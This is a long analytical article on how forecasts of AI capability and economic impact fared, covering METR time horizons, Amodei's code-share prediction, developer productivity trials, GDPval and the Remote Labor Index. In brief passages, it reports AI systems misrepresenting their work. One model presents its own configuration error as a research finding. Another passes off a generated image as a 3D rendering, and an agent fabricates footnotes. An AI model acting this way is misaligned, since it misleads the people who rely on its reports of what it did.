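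Human completion times are also uncertain. METR ignores failed human attempts, although people who fail a task might well have needed longer than those who succeed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28% to 47% but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all horizons are too short by the same factor, the line on METR's graph is too low but its slope is right. The slope could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

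Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem, which is that equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. They let the curve relating difficulty to human time bend where the data required it, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they point out that the curve might have another flat stretch at task lengths beyond today's, where horizons would jump without much change in the models, or a steep one, where progress would appear to stall.

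Very long tasks may also be collections of shorter ones. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because people could split it up. Cotra argues that most software projects lasting months can partly be split up in the same way. If so, a model that can reliably do two weeks of work might manage much longer projects by dividing them among copies of itself, and its horizon could rise sharply. She doubts this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

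### The gap between 50% and 80%

METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. For a while in early 2026, the two trends seemed to diverge. The longest 50% horizon was about 12 hours, eight times the longest 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, whereas GPT-5's ratio had been 5.5. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* debated whether the trends had really diverged. One noted that Opus 4.6 was close to the existing straight trend line for the 80% horizon, and another suggested that noise had inflated the recent 50% estimates.

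The ratio between Mythos Preview's two horizons is about five, which somewhat supports the noise explanation. But the 16-hour figure was a minimum, so the true ratio could be higher.

If the 50% horizon is 5.5 times as long as the 80% horizon, the 80% horizon is about two and a half doublings behind. With a four-month doubling time, models reach a given task length at 80% success about ten months after they reach it at 50%. Even then they fail one task in five, and they would fail more often on longer work, where errors compound.

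### Carrying the trend to other professions

The case for using the trend is fairly good for software. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time a task takes a human strongly predicts whether a model will complete it. It suggests, plausibly, that this is because models seem to have more trouble stringing many steps together than with the knowledge needed for any one step. The exponential trend has also held through two changes of tasks. A forecaster who extended the recent part of the trend in late 2025 would have done better than Cotra, LEAP's experts or anyone who assumed no change.

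Much of this depends on the kind of work METR tests, which is self-contained and can be checked by a program. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent speedup is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can easily train models by rewarding correct answers. No equivalent automatic check exists for whether a lawyer has given a client good advice. In METR's studies, models did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work than when automatic tests did.

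METR's November update added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often questioned claims about AI, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised, according to Newsroom America. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its capability index.

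In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converts models' capability-index scores into METR horizons and compares them with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies. At 80% success, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that difference could come from the conversion, and the companies measure different work in different ways. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, so even if horizons for real work also doubled every four months, they would be about 20 months behind the trend. Naam thinks the gap is growing.

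METR also found that horizons grew exponentially in several other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A forecaster who wants to use the trend for law or medicine would therefore have to time lawyers or doctors on suitable tasks and run models on the same ones, rather than start from the software figure. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) did this for a set of mathematical programming problems and warns that the resulting horizons depend on the choice of people and tasks.

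Measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete only makes sense if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. METR found little relation between task length and difficulty for models in video understanding, and Nguyen and Fithian cite similar results from a broad range of economically relevant work. If a model reviews a 200-page contract about as well as a 20-page one, but misses the same kind of clause in both, the hours a lawyer would need poorly predict which contracts the model can handle.

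## Forecasts of how much code AI would write and how much time it would save

Most people who forecast METR's time horizons in early 2026 underestimated them. Those horizons measure performance on self-contained test tasks. Two sets of forecasts from early 2025 about programmers' ordinary work were too high. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted how much code AI would soon write, and developers and outside experts predicted how much time AI would save in a METR experiment.

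### Amodei's 90% forecast

On March 10, 2025, Amodei described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". The deadlines were therefore September 10, 2025 for the first forecast and March 10, 2026 for the second.

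He also said that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, how to design it, how it fits with other people's code and whether it is secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as they still had these tasks, though he thought AI would eventually take over these too.

In his forecast, he didn't specify whose code he meant, or whether a line counts as soon as AI writes it or only once developers merge it into a project's shared code. He also gave no probability. Some later accounts added details he hadn't given. For example, The Information, a technology news site, wrote in September 2025 that he had predicted AI would write 90% of "all code".

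### What share AI wrote

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research in October 2025, just over seven months after the forecast, was the most careful check. It interpreted Amodei's forecast charitably, as applying only to Anthropic. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines Anthropic merged, and around 90% on a minority of teams. The share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if all useful code is counted, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away. These figures rest partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check them.

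Amodei defended the forecast twice. In September he put Claude's share of Anthropic's code at "70, 80, 90%". In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but not uniformly. Redwood objects that 70% is very different from 90%, and that journalists understandably reported his first answer to Benioff without the correction. It also points out that people often misquote Amodei by dropping the "may" from his twelve-month forecast.

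Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged at Anthropic as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Its share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude edit and run code. The 80% figure is conservative because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90% or more if scripts and experimental code are included.

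The share is much lower outside the leading labs. DX, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity, asked developers at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code AI had written. The average for the first quarter of 2026 was about 30%, little changed from the quarter before. These are developers' own guesses, but even twice that share would be far below 90%.

| Reading of the forecast | Around the September 2025 deadline | 2026 | Result |
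|---|---|---|---|
| All software, merged code | 20–25% | about 30% | Wrong by a wide margin |
| All software, all code AI generates | about 40% | no good figure | Probably wrong |
| Anthropic, merged code | about 50% | over 80% | Wrong at the deadline, close in 2026 |
| Anthropic, including scripts and experiments | closer to 90% than 50% | 90% or more | Unclear at the deadline, right later |

(The 2025 figures for all software are weak. The Information got them by asking Claude, which worked them out from industry surveys and gave Amodei's prediction an F.)

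The first row fits Amodei's words best, since he was talking about the world rather than one company. But the third row is the most useful for judging his forecast, because its data are better. Redwood took his range of three to six months to imply about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, which gives a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have received. If Anthropic's share was 3% in early 2025, a forecast of no change would have missed October's 50% by 47 points, while Amodei's 90% missed it by 40, only slightly less. By the following May, however, his figure was within 10 points, and a forecast of no change would have been off by more than 75.

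Redwood guessed that AI would be writing 90% of merged code nine to fifteen months after Amodei's forecast, or by June 2026 at the latest. That may have been slightly early too. If the share rose from 50% in October to 80% in May and kept rising at the same rate in logits, it would have reached 90% around September 2026, a year after Amodei's deadline.

The twelve-month forecast can't be scored properly because "may" allows for either outcome. AI was not writing "essentially all" of the code at Anthropic by March 2026, when its share of merged code was probably still below the May figure.

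### Why 90% of the code is not 90% of the work

Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisits the forecast, which the blogger had saved for a year expecting it to be wrong. The post suggests that AI may well have written 90% of all new lines of code by March 2026, because people were using it to make programs that nobody would otherwise have written. It gives no data, but its reasoning matters because it shows that AI's share can reach 90% without programmers writing any less. This would happen if they still wrote 100 lines a day and AI added 900.

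Anthropic's engineers may still be writing about as much code themselves as they did in 2024, even though Claude writes more than 80% of the code they merge. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of that, the other 20% would be 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. The true figure is lower because Claude's share was higher and some of the remaining code was generated automatically.

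Anthropic says that eightfold growth in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. How much it overstates it is disputed:

- In March 2026 the median of 130 Anthropic research staff estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the truth was somewhat lower.
- Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that eight times as much code implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if each line is as good and as concise as before. Some of his METR colleagues disagree.
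- Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it cheap to produce code of little value.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as a year earlier, but it doesn't settle this question. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the speedup.

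### METR's trial with experienced developers

People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable. The best evidence for this is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who worked regularly on large open-source projects. On average, the developers had five years' experience on their project, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

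The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours on average. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use it. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, reported how long they spent, and submitted the finished code for their project's usual review.

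The team measured the effect as

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

A negative number means that AI saved time. The team also adjusted for how hard the developers had expected each task to be, because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. It asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to forecast the result, and offered to pay them more for accurate forecasts. The next table applies each forecast to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI:

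| | Change in time | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 |
| No change | 0% | 100 |
| Result | +19% | 119 |

AI made the developers slower, but the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39% more time. Even at 2%, the developers' forecast would have missed by 26 points and the experts' by about 40, so a forecast of no change would have been more accurate than those of all three groups.

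The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). But they misjudged the effect of AI, and after weeks of using it they still believed it had saved them time.

### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations, using the screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found support for five.

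The developers were too optimistic about AI and so used it when it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add, and the slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, and AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each one worked. Its output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up what it produced.

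The evidence was against six explanations for the slowdown, including cheating, outdated models and an unfamiliar editor. AI slowed developers by 24% even when their editor was much like their usual one. The evidence was mixed or unclear for the other nine explanations, which included time spent waiting for AI to respond. The study had only 16 developers, so none of these comparisons is strong, and the team presents them as suggestive.

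Most of the explanations supported by the evidence are specific to experts working on old, complicated projects, so the result doesn't show that AI slowed down programmers in general in 2025. The team said AI might well save time on new projects or unfamiliar code. But the economists and machine-learning experts had detailed information about the developers and their projects, so they can't attribute their wrong forecasts to having imagined an easier setting.

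### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, suggested that AI sped developers up, the opposite of the first trial's finding. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include zero.

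METR doesn't trust these figures, because too many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to let chance decide whether they could use AI.

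This makes the measured benefit too small. If AI saves 80% of the time on a fifth of a developer's work and nothing on the rest, it saves 16% overall, but the trial will show no saving if the developer withholds that fifth. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) offers some support for this explanation. AI made work about 6% faster across the whole sample, but 12% faster on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, which are the tasks they would be most likely to withhold.

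METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound, but it is harder to tell whether some other problems raised or lowered the estimate. For example, developers who ran several AI agents at once often did something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. AI had probably begun to save these developers time by early 2026, but nobody knows whether it saved them close to the 38% or 39% that experts had forecast a year earlier.

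Researchers can avoid the refusals by giving everyone AI and varying the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from November in which people had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. The gain is large, but it comes from a single task with a clear score, and it doesn't show how either group compares with people working without AI.

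METR (2026) relied on self-reports instead, surveying 349 technical workers between February and April. The workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The first estimate is a reason to be careful with the others, because March 2025 fell in the middle of the trial in which developers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

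### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough

The slowdown was surprising because the best models could already solve around half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified when the first trial started. Part of the explanation is that a fix can pass the benchmark's tests without satisfying a project's maintainers.

To find out how often that happens, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 patches, or proposed code changes, by five AI models, along with 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR adjusted the models' results for this strictness. A model with 34% of its patches approved would get an adjusted score of 50%.

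Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Scores based on their decisions were 24 percentage points lower on average than the benchmark's own (35 points without the adjustment). Some rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke something else, while others worked but were badly written. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its failures were less serious, as more of them passed the tests and fell short only on style.

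The 2025 survey's median forecast for the best test score was 88%, and the best score turned out to be 80.9%. If METR's average gap between test scores and maintainers' judgments applied to that model, its adjusted score with maintainers would be about 57%. A forecaster who read the 88% as the share of bugs that AI would fix well enough to use would then have been 31 points too high, 7 from the forecast itself and 24 from treating a test score as a measure of usable work.

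Subtracting 24 points from every coding benchmark score would be a mistake, though. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually get to revise. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that some check for one particular solution and so can reject others that work, but METR found only one such case among the 27 issues it checked.

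Whether the gap is growing matters even more for forecasting. Maintainers' approval rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, so extending the benchmark's trend would overstate progress more each year. But METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference mostly disappears among models that were the best available at release.

### More code, but not much more software

Larger studies of companies show a similar gap at the next stage, between code and finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms from 2021 to March 2026 and compared those that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. AI agents led firms to produce 30% more lines of code, but the number of tasks they finished didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Code review had become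 the bottleneck, with reviews taking longer and more changes needing revision.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports larger effects from another study, but the gains again shrank between writing code and releasing software. Developers using AI increased their coding activity by up to 180%, started 50% more projects and released 30% more software, but downloads of their apps didn't rise to match.

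Anthropic has had the same trouble with review, and explains it with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a task takes up a fraction *f* of a project's time and AI makes that task *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.6 times as fast. If review used to take another 20% and now takes twice as long, that falls to 1.2 times. A forecaster who correctly predicted the tenfold improvement in coding could still be badly wrong about how much faster the project would go.

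Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, though he wouldn't have predicted the specific direction of code. That margin is much wider than the three-to-six-month window he had given. He was closer on what models could do than on how much people outside Anthropic would use them. Other firms can buy most of the models that write Anthropic's code, yet AI writes over 80% of merged code at Anthropic and about 30% at the firms DX surveyed. Forecasts of capability from the same period were mostly about right or too low, as with Cybench and METR's time horizons. Amodei and the experts in METR's trial, whose forecasts were too high, assumed that once a model could write the code, the rest of the work would speed up with it.

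## Forecasts for complete work products: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

The forecasts about programmers' work were too high partly because code still has to pass review and fit into a product. Two newer benchmarks avoid that problem because they evaluate finished work, such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or an architect's floor plan. OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025, and at launch the best model matched or beat professionals in nearly half of the comparisons. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index that October, and the best system completed 2.5% of the projects.

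### How GDPval compares models with experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, it includes the mainly digital occupations that earn the most in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, drawing on their own jobs. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

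The published win rates come from only 220 of the 1,320 tasks because human grading is slow, with a typical comparison taking more than an hour. Each model did each of these tasks three times, and three experts compared each attempt with a professional's version without being told which was which, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The experts could sometimes guess, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

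Claude Opus 4.1 did best on GDPval, where experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. OpenAI also trained a model to grade the work. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for them.

GDPval leaves out physical work and tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or talking to other people. The prompt contains all the context, so the model never has to work out what the client wants. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context.

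### An extrapolation from three models

Soon after GDPval came out, a post on the forum LessWrong extrapolated its win rates. The post fitted a straight line to the logits of the win rates for the three models that had beaten every earlier one. By that trend, a model released at the time would already outperform the expert on an average task, and experts would prefer models' work 75% of the time by mid-2026 and 95% of the time by late 2027.

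On this line, the odds of a win rise about sixfold between the two dates, from 3 to 1 (a 75% win rate) to 19 to 1 (95%), or about 1.3 logits a year. Extended back from mid-2026 at that rate, the line crosses 50% in about September 2025.

Three points are too few to show whether the line is straight. The post called its forecast highly uncertain for that reason, even though the fit was close, and included a request for results from models released between GPT-4o and o3, the largest gap in the data. The choice of scale has little effect on the mid-2026 forecast but a large effect on the late-2027 one. A straight line through the win rates themselves, with the same slope at 50%, gives about 77% in mid-2026 and over 120% in late 2027.

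If ties count, the forecast for mid-2026 came true early. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 won or tied 83.0% in March 2026. The line implies about 60% and 66% for those months, which is 11 and 17 points too low. A forecast of no change from 47.6% would have been 35 points too low for March.

But the post refers to experts *preferring* the model's work, which suggests outright wins. If ties don't count, GPT-5.4 reached 75% only if they made up no more than 8 of its 83 percentage points. Ratings from GDPval-AA, a variant of the test, don't help because they compare models with each other rather than with professionals. The website CodingFleet lists 1932 for Claude Fable 5 and 1769 for GPT-5.5, so if these work like chess ratings, Fable 5 would beat GPT-5.5 about 72% of the time.

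The forecast for late 2027 is still open, and disagreement among graders could keep it from coming true. Suppose one of the two pieces of work is always really better, and each expert spots it with probability *q*. Two experts then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Agreement of 71% gives a *q* of about 82%, so a model that was better on every task would still win only about 82% of comparisons. Experts would presumably disagree less if the model's work were far better, so it could still win 95%. But there may be no official score to check by then. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, lists results on dozens of benchmarks but not on GDPval.

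### The Remote Labor Index, from 2.5% to 41.3%

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) took the projects in *Remote Labor Index* from freelancers on the website Upwork. They collected 550 and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It leaves out physical labour, work that requires dealing with clients (such as tutoring) and work that takes a long time to evaluate (such as improving a website's search ranking).

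Evaluators decide whether a client would accept the AI's work by comparing it with the freelancer's. Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Equivalent out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
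| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs now put the July score at 15.8%, down from the 16.1% first reported. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the score would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all 22 projects that evaluators couldn't finish.

The November score comes from *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), which takes it from Anthropic's comparisons at the launch of Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. Hinchcliffe notes that the record has doubled roughly every three months but warns against extrapolating that pace. One more doubling would give 83%, and a second would give 165%, which is impossible.

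July's jump reflects both better models and the Center for AI Safety's improvements to the setup. Each model now had a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and, where needed, a powerful graphics chip. A second AI agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The Center for AI Safety didn't report results for Opus 4.6 under these conditions, so readers can't tell how much of the jump came from the setup and how much from the models.

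### Why the same model did well on one test and badly on the other

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval. The same model completed 2.5% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index.

The biggest difference is probably the kind of work. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, while the Remote Labor Index includes a lot of 3D modelling, architecture, animation and audio. The early systems' few successes on the index were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, some of which are close to what GDPval tests. Among the failures, Scale Labs judged 45.6% to be amateurish and 35.7% incomplete, and 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files. (Some projects failed in more than one way.)

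File formats caused trouble on both tests. On GDPval, more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 made had stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues removed them with a prompt that told the model, among other things, to convert its files to images and check them. The prompt also raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 points. The Remote Labor Index involves 72 file types, according to 新智元, and a model often has to operate specialist software to produce them.

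The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index don't fall as projects get longer and, if anything, rise slightly. Length therefore doesn't seem to explain the difference in results between the index and GDPval, even though the index's projects took people 28.9 hours on average and GDPval tasks took seven. Models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's finding that longer tasks are harder for models doesn't hold for this mix of work.

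The judging also differs, though less than the terms "preference" and "acceptance" suggest, because graders on both tests compare the AI's work with a professional's. GDPval graders pick the better of two pieces of work, and the better one may still need fixing. On the Remote Labor Index, graders can reject an otherwise excellent project over one missing file.

### How a pass mark turns steady progress into a jump

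Suppose a project has ten parts and the client accepts it only if all ten are good enough. If a model gets each part right with probability *p*, and the parts are independent, the chance that the client accepts the project is *p*¹⁰:

| Parts the model gets right | Projects the client accepts |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 75% | 6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 85% | 20% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Each row shows a five-point gain in the quality of the parts. The first gain adds 3 points to the acceptance rate, and the last adds 25.

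Real parts aren't independent, but Epoch AI saw the same effect when it tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average, yet Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. The team had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

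The pass mark also changes how the record on the Remote Labor Index looks. Suppose the quality of a model's projects follows a bell curve, and that better models shift the curve without changing its shape. Each automation rate then shows how far the average project falls below the pass mark:

| Automation rate | Standard deviations below the pass mark | Gain since the previous record |
|---|---|---|
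| 2.5% | 1.96 | |
| 4.17% | 1.73 | 0.23 |
| 15.8% | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 41.3% | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The last two gains in quality are almost the same size, but one added 12 percentage points and the other added 25. The pass mark doesn't explain everything, since both quality gains are about three times as large as the one before them. Some of that increase must come from the better setup, and some probably comes from faster progress.

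Near a pass mark, a small difference in strictness also has a large effect on the pass rate. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it passed about 3% of older models' projects, as human evaluators had. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 6.25% and 8.33%. On the bell curve, the judge was only 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations more lenient than the humans. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, but a forecaster who relied on its scores would have overestimated the automation rate by a factor of two to three.

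Part of the trouble is that checking this work takes the same skills as doing it. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a photorealistic picture instead of rendering its crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

In mid-June 2026 Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a Scale AI researcher who had helped create the Remote Labor Index, expected no rapid improvement in AI agents, according to 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026). The highest score on the index had risen by less than two points in almost eight months, but it nearly quadrupled within the next four weeks. Sehwag gave no number or deadline, so the forecast can't be scored, but the episode shows how misleading a nearly flat pass rate can be. Scale Labs also rates models by comparing their work with each other's, and those ratings were a better guide because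 they had been rising steadily while almost every project failed.

AI Digest's survey for 2026 includes a question about the best score on the Remote Labor Index by December 31. Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score by Dec 31* is a market on the same question, on a site where people bet with play money. Early in 2026 its odds were:

| Best score by the end of 2026 | Probability |
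|---|---|
| Below 10% | 6% |
| 10–20% | 20% |
| 20–30% | 24% |
| 30–40% | 18% |
| 40–50% | 11% |
| 50% or more | 22% |

(The rounded figures add up to 101%.) The traders' median forecast was about 30% when the record was still below 5%, so they expected a large rise. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% is above that median but not very surprising, since they gave a score of 40% or more a one-in-three chance. A forecast of no change would have missed by over 35 points.

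The question is unresolved. A better score could appear before the deadline, and the rules could also exclude this one. They require a figure from an official Scale AI or Center for AI Safety release, and the AI must not cost more than people would for the same work. For a model that completes 40% of the projects, the allowance is based on the prices of the cheapest 40%, with each failed project counted at the highest of those prices. Since the median price is $200, the allowance can't exceed $200 per project and is probably well below that. Fable 5's limit in July was $150, so a model that spent close to that on every project might not qualify. Eli Lifland, the forecaster who entered the 2021 contest, makes the final decision.

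### Does GDPval predict automation?

Epoch AI argued in February 2026 that GDPval had failed as an early indicator of job automation, because models had matched the experts shortly after its release, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. Epoch AI thinks this happened because benchmarks have to run quickly and automatically, which limits them to clean tasks with a clear end point. That explanation doesn't fit GDPval very well, since experts spent more than an hour on each comparison for its main results, though Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are clean.

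Patwardhan and colleagues had already given the best reply. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because regulations, habits and procedures had to change first. Economic data therefore lag behind what a technology can do, and OpenAI built GDPval to measure capability before adoption catches up. A few months of muted economic effects can't show that GDPval has failed as an early indicator.

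Slow adoption doesn't explain why models fail at work that someone actually gives them, though. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over three of his own tasks for the February article. Claude Code rebuilt the web interface of an economic model, but with wrong results and missing features. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article with so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT's Atlas browser copied the main text of a finished article to a newsletter site and then made up the footnotes. Ho also forecast when AI would do each task well enough for him to use the result:

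| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface | 10% | late 2027 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish an article on two websites | 10% | mid-2028 |

These forecasts are also unresolved. In November, Hong found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees. That is consistent with the low odds Ho gave for 2026, although the finding comes from a wider set of tasks.

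The failures Ho reported and GPT-5.2's 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index are better evidence against GDPval than the economic data. They show that a model could match experts on GDPval and still fail at most work that arrives with less context or in unfamiliar formats. But the best score on the index rose to 41.3% within a year of GPT-5.2's release. Readers who took parity on GDPval as a sign that models would soon do much more of this work were right, even though models could not yet do most of it.

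## Forecasts for medicine, from licensing exams to radiology

People who forecast what AI will do in medicine often conflate three claims: that a model will answer medical questions correctly, that doctors will do better work with its help, and that the job itself will change. The best-known forecast in the field, made six years before ChatGPT was released, conflates the first and third.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

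In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. In the fullest version of the quotation (Smith, 2025), he called it "completely obvious within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", then added, "It might be ten years". That set a deadline of 2021, or 2026 at the latest. He was referring to image classifiers, programs that learn to recognise particular things in pictures, not to language models.

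Later accounts changed Hinton's forecast. Marcus, in *Promises are cheap*, leaves out Hinton's ten-year figure. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* describes a prediction that AI would do everything radiologists do, a broader claim than Hinton made. Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates the prediction from Hinton's advice about training radiologists. Hinton was well placed to predict how well machines would diagnose images, but whether to train radiologists depended on many things outside his field.

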